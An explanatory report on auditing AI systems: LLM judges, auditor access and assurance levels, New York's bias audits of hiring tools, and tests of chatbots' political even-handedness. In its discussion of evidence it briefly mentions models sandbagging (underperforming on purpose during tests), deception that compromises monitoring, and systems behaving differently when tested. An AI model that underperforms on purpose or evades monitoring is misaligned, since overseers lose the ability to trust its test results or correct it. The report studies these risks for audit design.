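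A judge that can't measure the failure rate efficiently may still be useful for sorting answers. If people read 300 of the answers it flagged and 1,200 of those it passed, they would expect to find about 94 failures in the first group and one in the second. Weighting these results by the groups' real sizes again gives a failure rate of about 1%, with a margin of error roughly half that of a simple random sample of 1,500 answers. This method doesn't need the judge's error rates, but its margin of error is approximate because it depends on one or two failures among the passed answers.

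Auditors also have to recheck the judge when the audited system changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a combined score (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.53 on one model's answers and only 0.18 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on just one of them could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. If the bank replaced its chatbot's model, the old correction could show an improvement that never happened.

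### What each kind of access can support

All of these calculations depend on the outputs the auditor can obtain. The kind of access the auditor has determines which outputs those are and what questions the auditor can answer besides how often the outputs fail.

| Access | Claims it can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | The tested system gives certain answers; an answer changes when only a name in the question changes | How often users meet the problem, and what causes it |
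| Production logs | The failure rate among recorded outputs over a certain period | Behaviour on inputs that nobody has sent yet, and traffic missing from the logs |
| Internal records and staff | What the company knew, what tests it ran, who approved a release | What the live system actually does |
| Model internals | The model has a capability that its filters hide; a particular mechanism contributes to a failure | Whether the problem reaches users |

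Auditors disagree about how much they can learn from queries alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a system by trying some of them. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and ordinary test sets miss failures that need an unusual trigger. Someone who can only send queries also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may lack the information, or a filter may be blocking an answer that would get through if the filter failed.

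Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can see and alter the model's internals. For example, they can train it a little further to find out whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. They can also use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that cause failures, which is faster than trial and error. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data, code and the company's own test results, which auditors can use to trace a problem to the decision that caused it and to choose better tests.

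Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum for any audit, mainly because it provides evidence about the specific model under audit. Training data and training methods don't provide this evidence, because the same data can produce many models that behave differently. Black-box tests also reveal fewer trade secrets, and auditors can reuse them when a company changes the design of its model.

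The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned this only from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone with access to the ranking objective could have questioned it much earlier. But Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access when an auditor is comparing selection rates in hiring, provided the auditor knows what the real applicants are like. This seems right, since the claim concerns only results.

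The usual objection to deeper access is that secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run whatever tests they like on a model without being able to copy it. This is not yet routine for frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out one such secure environment, but only with small systems outside production.

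### Whether the evidence matches the live system

Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor tests the system that people use. Brundage and colleagues describe how the tested system and the one in use can come to differ even when the underlying model stays the same. A company may change the standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' questions to another model. The bank's auditor could test a copy of the chatbot in March and report on it correctly, while customers have been using a different configuration since April.

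One remedy is to send the same questions to the audited copy and the live service and test statistically whether the answers come from the same model. The auditor can also record the exact configuration and state that the conclusions expire if it changes. Neither helps if the company has other systems the auditor doesn't know about, such as an internal version with fewer restrictions.

A system or a company may also behave differently during a test. A developer who knows the questions can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. Auditors can make this less likely by keeping the questions secret and sampling ordinary traffic. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Detecting this may require access to the model's internals.

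Logs avoid some of these problems because they come from real use, but someone could have altered them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sorts records by who could falsify them without detection. A system's own account of what it did is the weakest evidence. A log held by the operator is better because the system can't rewrite it, but the operator still can. If the operator deposits a short digital fingerprint of the records with an outside witness, any later change can be detected because the altered records won't match the fingerprint. The operator could still invent a record before fingerprinting it. Preventing that takes special hardware that certifies which program produced the record, and the auditor then has to trust the hardware.

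A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that fingerprinted the contents of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. A fingerprint of part of a page is not evidence about the rest, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it leaves out.

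### Two schemes for grading audits

Audits differ so much in access and evidence that two groups of researchers have proposed grading how much readers should rely on them. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI companies. A higher level requires more time and access and rules out more ways the audit's conclusions could be wrong.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
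|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal information | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
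| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, a million dollars or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at higher levels. In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the top two levels not yet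 feasible.

Ghanem and Al-Bander, writing in September 2026 about AI agents, give separate grades from 0 to 3 for the auditor's independence, what they call "substrate", and the evidence. Substrate means the model family, tools and other components on which an AI system depends. Its grade concerns what the auditor's own AI shares with the audited system, because two copies of a model tend to miss the same faults.

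| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The system's operators review themselves | Another team in the same reporting line | An outside firm that the auditee hires and pays | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| What the auditor's AI shares with the system | The same model and tools | A different version, but shared tools or safeguards | At most a cloud provider | No learned component |
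| Who could falsify records unnoticed | The system itself | The operator or provider | A provider that invents records before sealing them | Someone who compromises the secure hardware |

The lowest of the three numbers is the overall grade. Adding auditors doesn't raise the second number if they all rely on similar models. For n auditors whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of effectively independent opinions is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, that number stays below two no matter how many auditors there are. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine model judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.44. Even judges from different companies seem to share many blind spots.

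The bank's chatbot can serve as a test for both schemes, although Brundage and colleagues had larger companies in mind. Suppose the bank pays an outside firm to spend five weeks sending the chatbot questions and reading a few internal documents. The firm uses the chatbot's underlying model to judge the answers and takes the failure counts from a log that the bank's engineers could edit. This audit is roughly AAL-1. Under the other scheme, it scores 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its grade is 0.

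If the firm switches to another vendor's model and tools, the grade rises to 1. If the bank also signs its records and deposits their fingerprints with an outside witness, it rises to 2. The audit is still at AAL-1, since the firm has spent no more time at the bank and seen no more of its systems. If the firm instead keeps the original judge and the editable log, but stays for six months, interviews staff, examines part of the model's internals, repeats the bank's own tests and confirms that it is testing the live version, the audit could qualify as AAL-2, yet the grade would be 0 again. A reader would want both the level, which mostly reflects how deeply the auditor looked, and the grade, which reflects how easily shared faults, altered records or the auditee's influence could have spoiled the result.

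The single grade also leaves out a lot of information. In calculations by Ghanem and Al-Bander, an internal team with different AI tools and certified records (1, 3, 3) gets a lower grade than an outside firm with a 2 on every count, but catches more faults in the worst case. The calculations use assumed error rates, so they don't prove that the internal team would do better in practice. But they are a good reason to publish all three numbers, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

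Neither scheme would necessarily reveal that the bank's grading rule ignores omitted exemptions. A firm could apply that rule and still reach AAL-2 and score 2 on every count. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, but they treat this as a principle separate from the levels. Ghanem and Al-Bander state that their grade doesn't cover whether the auditor asked the right questions.

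## Impartiality between groups of people in hiring tools

A New York City rule prescribes what auditors of hiring tools must calculate. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

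The audits compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations of the two, such as Black women with white men. They don't cover age or disability, although one of the main US lawsuits over algorithmic screening, Mobley v. Workday, concerns age. A court has given preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to pursue the case together, as Barach (2026) notes in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*.

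### What the auditor calculates

The city's rule, published in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), defines the selection rate as the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward or puts in a certain class. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the men's rate is 25% and the women's is 20%, so for women:

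impact ratio = 20% / 25% = 0.80

Some tools only score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates.

The median may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that cut-offs vary widely between employers.

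Readers usually compare an impact ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines from 1978, US agencies have generally regarded a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the first example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been lower if the tool had selected 59 of them instead of 60. A single decision shouldn't change the conclusion, because with so few applicants the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.60 to 1.06. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

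Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.30 has met the audit requirement once it posts the number, and under this law it can keep using the tool without fixing it, though other discrimination laws still apply. According to Wright and colleagues, publishing the results is supposed to let applicants avoid biased tools, which gives employers and vendors a reason to improve them.

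### Small groups, pooled employers and missing data

In a small group, a few decisions can change the ratio substantially. Suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 25% and another group has 20 applicants. If the tool selects three of them, their rate is 15% and their ratio is 0.60. If it selects five, their ratio is 1.00. In the city's own worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The hypothetical tool selected 7 of 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

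The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish the group's size and selection rate and justify the omission. A percentage threshold is an odd way to handle small samples, because it can exclude large groups and include very small ones. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, though that is enough people for a good estimate. In another of the city's examples, with 168 people, four Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include their ratio.

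In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas, argue that the city should drop the exemption because it lets audits leave out the groups most vulnerable to bias, such as Native Americans. Wright and colleagues found that published audits had omitted 20% of their impact ratios under it.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This can hide a disparity at one of them:

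| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 70 of 300 (23.3%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.86 |

Employer A can post the 0.86 as its own result, as long as it gave the auditor its data. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer. If each employer selects men and women at equal rates, but a larger share of women than men apply to the more selective one, the women's pooled rate will be lower than the men's.

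Gerchick and colleagues collected published audits and often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted audits of tools made by HireVue, and some of the results were identical. Gerchick and colleagues think these results likely came from the same underlying analyses. The rule permits this, but it means that an applicant to JetBlue can learn little about the company's own hiring from the audit it posted.

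Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% reported such gaps, and several were missing this information for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it:

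lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unidentified)

highest rate = (selected + unidentified) / (applicants + unidentified)

Suppose another 50 people in the first example didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 60/350, or 17%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 110/350 and the ratio 1.26. Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these people had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

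Some audits use test data instead of data from real applicants. The rule allows this when an employer has too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one of them, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Such scores will tend to be about equal across groups, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

A correct impact ratio covers only one step in hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that a tool's results may show who ranked highly without showing who was hired. Suppose a CV screen, an online test and an interview each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for women. Each step passes the four-fifths rule, but women get through all three at about 61% (0.85³) of the men's rate.

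### When measures of impartiality disagree

The impact ratio does not account for how qualified the selected applicants were. This is a practical advantage, since employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job. But other definitions of impartiality do, and a tool can satisfy one definition while failing another.

One alternative compares error rates. A tool passes if it rejects qualified men and qualified women equally often, and also wrongly accepts unqualified men and women equally often. Another is the counterfactual test, in which the auditor changes only the applicant's name or sex and checks whether the decision changes. Imagine that an employer gives every applicant a skills test and so knows which of them are qualified:

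| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 80 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 15 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% |

The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group, so both groups have the same error rates. If it doesn't use names or sex as inputs, it also passes the counterfactual test. But its impact ratio is 0.61, far below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

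To reach 0.80 without selecting fewer men, the tool would have to select 72 women. Only 50 are qualified, so at least 22 of the 150 unqualified women would be selected. That is about 15% of them, compared with 10% of the unqualified men, so the error rates would no longer be equal. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because equal error rates produce unequal selection rates whenever the tool is better than chance at finding qualified people and one group has a larger share of them.

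The skills test determines which result matters more. If the test measures what the job requires, the tool finds good candidates equally well in both groups. If the test rewards an irrelevant skill that more men have learned, only the low impact ratio, of the three measures, points to the problem.

A hiring tool can select men and women at the same rate and still penalize women. Suppose a tool deducts five points from every CV with a woman's name, but the women who apply have stronger CVs than the men. The tool might select both groups at the same rate, for an impact ratio of 1.00. An auditor who swapped the names on the CVs would find the deduction.

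Swapping names won't reveal a tool that relies on some other sign of a person's background. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino give the example that a model can infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant speaks. Barach tries to address this with a method that first separates applicants' qualifications from features that indicate a protected group. It then sets those features to the values of the advantaged group, scores the applicant again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. The method needs only two queries per applicant.

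In a test on US census records, an income above $50,000 stood in for passing the screening. A reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the people who were denied a favourable result because of their protected features. A reviewer who chose decisions by group membership would have found only 6%. However, Barach used the same rescoring to determine who had been harmed, so the test can't show that the method uses the right features.

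That choice strongly affects how many decisions are flagged as biased. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because some of the attributes treated as qualifications were themselves related to sex or race. Barach counted weekly working hours as a qualification, for example. Someone who thinks hours mainly reflect who looks after the children would put them on the other list and find more biased decisions in the same data.

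### Language models that screen CVs

Researchers ran counterfactual tests on human recruiters long before employers had language models. In a correspondence audit, researchers answer job advertisements with invented applications and assign the names at random. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers responded to 9.65% of the CVs with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67.

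The same experiment is much faster with a language model and doesn't take up employers' time. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that rank documents by how well they match a query. They took more than 500 real CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations and varied the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and women's names in only 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a difference appeared, not how large it was, so a model that favoured white applicants very slightly in every comparison would score 100%.

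In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience and education, but gave Black men lower scores than other comparable applicants. At a given cut-off score, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

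A difference of three percentage points in selection rates would easily pass a New York audit. If the favoured group's selection rate is 25%, the impact ratio is 0.88. Yet among 10,000 applicants from the other group, 300 fewer would get an interview.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger differences, in the opposite direction for race. Simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to work in earlier experiments. But interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

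The three experiments used different models, prompts and tasks, and their results conflict on which groups language models favour. Developers have since replaced most of those models. An auditor therefore can't infer much about an employer's tool from published research, and should repeat the name test with the employer's own model, instructions and cut-off.

### How many employers posted audits

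A few months after Local Law 144 took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers found audits from 18 employers, including two reports that employers supplied when asked, and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

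The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a posted audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

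The students also missed notices that employers send only after someone applies. Most of the employers in the sample had recruited Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they couldn't find out why.

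Employers have a financial reason to keep bad results private. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and the nine in 386 ratios comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If every ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 38% of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one. Some of the low ratios will also be due to chance variation in small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing people by sex alone.

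The audits were often incomplete or wrong on simpler matters. Auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so more than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer started using the tool, although the law requires it. Only 13 of the 25 reports they had found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

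### Enforcement by the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some companies may have had more than one, and nobody has established that all 17 broke the law.

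Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. When deciding whether companies had complied, the department neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor asked the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both.

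All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply. It couldn't provide evidence about the harder problem of employers that use a tool and post nothing.

Complaints are unlikely to fill that gap. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even if the helpline worked, applicants could hardly complain about software that the employer hasn't disclosed.

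The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to go beyond a mainly complaint-driven approach. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the handling of complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the technology office. But it rejected most of what would expose employers that disclose nothing. It would not study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

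Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026), Cunningham and Witt still wrote that enforcement could tighten if the department adopted the recommendations. Meanwhile, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

Other states have not copied the yearly audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended, and has required them to tell employees about the AI. An Illinois employer with an impact ratio of 0.30 could therefore be breaking the law, although that ratio wouldn't by itself violate Local Law 144. Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and relies mainly on written notices. It doesn't require audits either, but a court hearing a discrimination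 claim may consider an employer's anti-bias testing.

### The federal four-fifths rule in 2026

The federal government is also withdrawing the standards behind New York's calculation. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of US employment discrimination law. Its opinions guide the executive branch but don't bind the courts. On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable under the law itself for practices with a discriminatory effect. Before the vote, the EEOC said its action wouldn't change how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

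New York auditors can still calculate impact ratios without the guidelines, because the city's rule contains its own formula. But the rule takes its race and sex categories from a form that large employers use to report their workforce to the federal government. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that reporting requirement, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to end it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may now have to define the categories itself.

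The effect on employers is harder to predict. If federal agencies stop treating a low ratio as evidence of discrimination, employers have less to fear from publishing one. More of them might then post their audits, but they would also have less reason to fix the tool.

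## Impartiality on contested political questions

Auditors of hiring tools in New York have a formula to apply, whatever its faults. Nobody has agreed on one for a chatbot's political answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a developer's account of its own tests, acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that there is no consensus on how to measure it. Published tests rely on at least four ideas of what an impartial chatbot does:

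- It gives each side equal help. Someone who wants an essay against gun control gets as good an essay as someone who wants one in favour.
- It presents both sides of a contested question.
- It declines to take a view of its own.
- Its answers match public opinion.

Take the question of whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A majority of Americans have supported it for decades, according to Gallup polls cited in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Five possible answers would fare as follows:

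| Answer | Presents both sides | Takes no view | Matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues only for abolition | No | No | No |
| Argues only for keeping it | No | No | Yes |
| Gives both cases, then recommends abolition | Yes | No | No |
| Gives both cases and stops | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuses to discuss politics | No | Yes | No |

No answer can pass in every column, because matching the majority means taking a view. Equal help isn't in the table because it can't be judged from a single answer. An auditor has to request an essay for each side and compare the two, much as an auditor of a hiring tool swaps the names on a CV. A chatbot that says it opposes the death penalty may still write both essays equally well. Another may take no view but write three full paragraphs for abolition and only a few bullet points against it.

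Anyone who wants both sides presented has to decide which positions deserve to be included. When the Washington Post asked six chatbots whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, only Google's Gemini gave an argument in favour, that it could strengthen the economy. Gemini's answer would score well on a test that counts sides, although many conservatives would also reject the idea. Matching answers to public opinion requires choosing a public, since an answer that suits American opinion may not suit Danish opinion, and the public can also be wrong about facts.

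Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot is at fault when it refuses to answer. OpenAI counts a refusal without a valid reason as a form of bias. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, instead treats refusals as a safeguard.

Another approach is to ask users whether they perceive a slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers that more users trusted. Measuring trust is useful, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts.

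### The developers' own measurements

Anthropic's test checks whether a model helps equally with requests from opposing political viewpoints. Each pair of requests covers the same topic, such as healthcare from a Democratic and a Republican position. The 1,350 pairs span 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both answers engage with the request and are similar in depth and strength of evidence. It also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing arguments and whether the tested model refused.

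In November 2025 the even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. But Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in only 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, partly because many of the prompts ask for a one-sided essay. The even-handedness score measures whether a model helps each side equally, so a high score doesn't imply that the model usually presents both sides.

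Anthropic had reasons to want a good result. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, notes that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. Because a Claude model had graded Claude's answers, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade some of them. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

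Much of the 92% agreement between Claude and GPT-5 could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. Two judges that each passed 90% of the pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. The two models may also make the same mistakes. They disagreed most over Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them because that answer didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as helpful.

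The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, compared how a model explained the same situation for different social groups, such as a Black and a white employee who are both interrupted in meetings. Under one grading method, asymmetry was higher when the prompts named the groups than when they only described people's roles (0.94 against 0.53). Under another, it was lower (0.66 against 0.94). Han's prompts concern social groups rather than parties, but judges of political essays also have to decide what counts as fair treatment.

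The models in Anthropic's comparison didn't run under the same conditions. Claude had its standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Gemini still came first, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5 could be due to those instructions.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, performed similarly to earlier models on "bias and integrity", and in July it called Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. In another system card, the document that accompanies a new model, the company also puts tests for social stereotypes and election integrity under that heading, so readers can't tell from these summaries whether political even-handedness has changed.

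OpenAI's test covers more kinds of bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative and an emotionally charged one from each side. A mildly conservative question about the border asks what an open border costs, for example, while the charged one claims that the country is being invaded. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

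- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's viewpoint;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side selectively;
- refusing without a valid reason.

The judge gives each answer a score from 0 (unbiased) to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so the scale is better for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is impartial.

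OpenAI also applied this method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so if one response in 1,000 is about politics, up to 10% of political answers could show bias under this estimate. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sample size. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 0.01% requires 30,000 responses with none biased.

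Brookings criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for a lack of transparency, which makes it unclear whether their tests measure the same thing or whether a company could game them. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions. Other researchers can so rerun Anthropic's test, but developers can also train their models on the prompts.

### The Washington Post's test

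In June 2026 the Washington Post tested whether chatbots present both sides of political questions. It put 30 questions to each of six chatbots and recorded whether the answers contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) covered the results on 24 June. The table shows the Post's results, as The Decoder reports them, alongside Anthropic's.

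| Developer | Even-handed pairs (Anthropic, November 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 40% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1: 95%; Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Opus 4.8: 43% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 80% |
| Meta | Llama 4: 66% | – |
| Gab | – | Arya: 50% |
| DeepSeek | – | V4 Pro: 70% |

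Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 is one answer out of 30.

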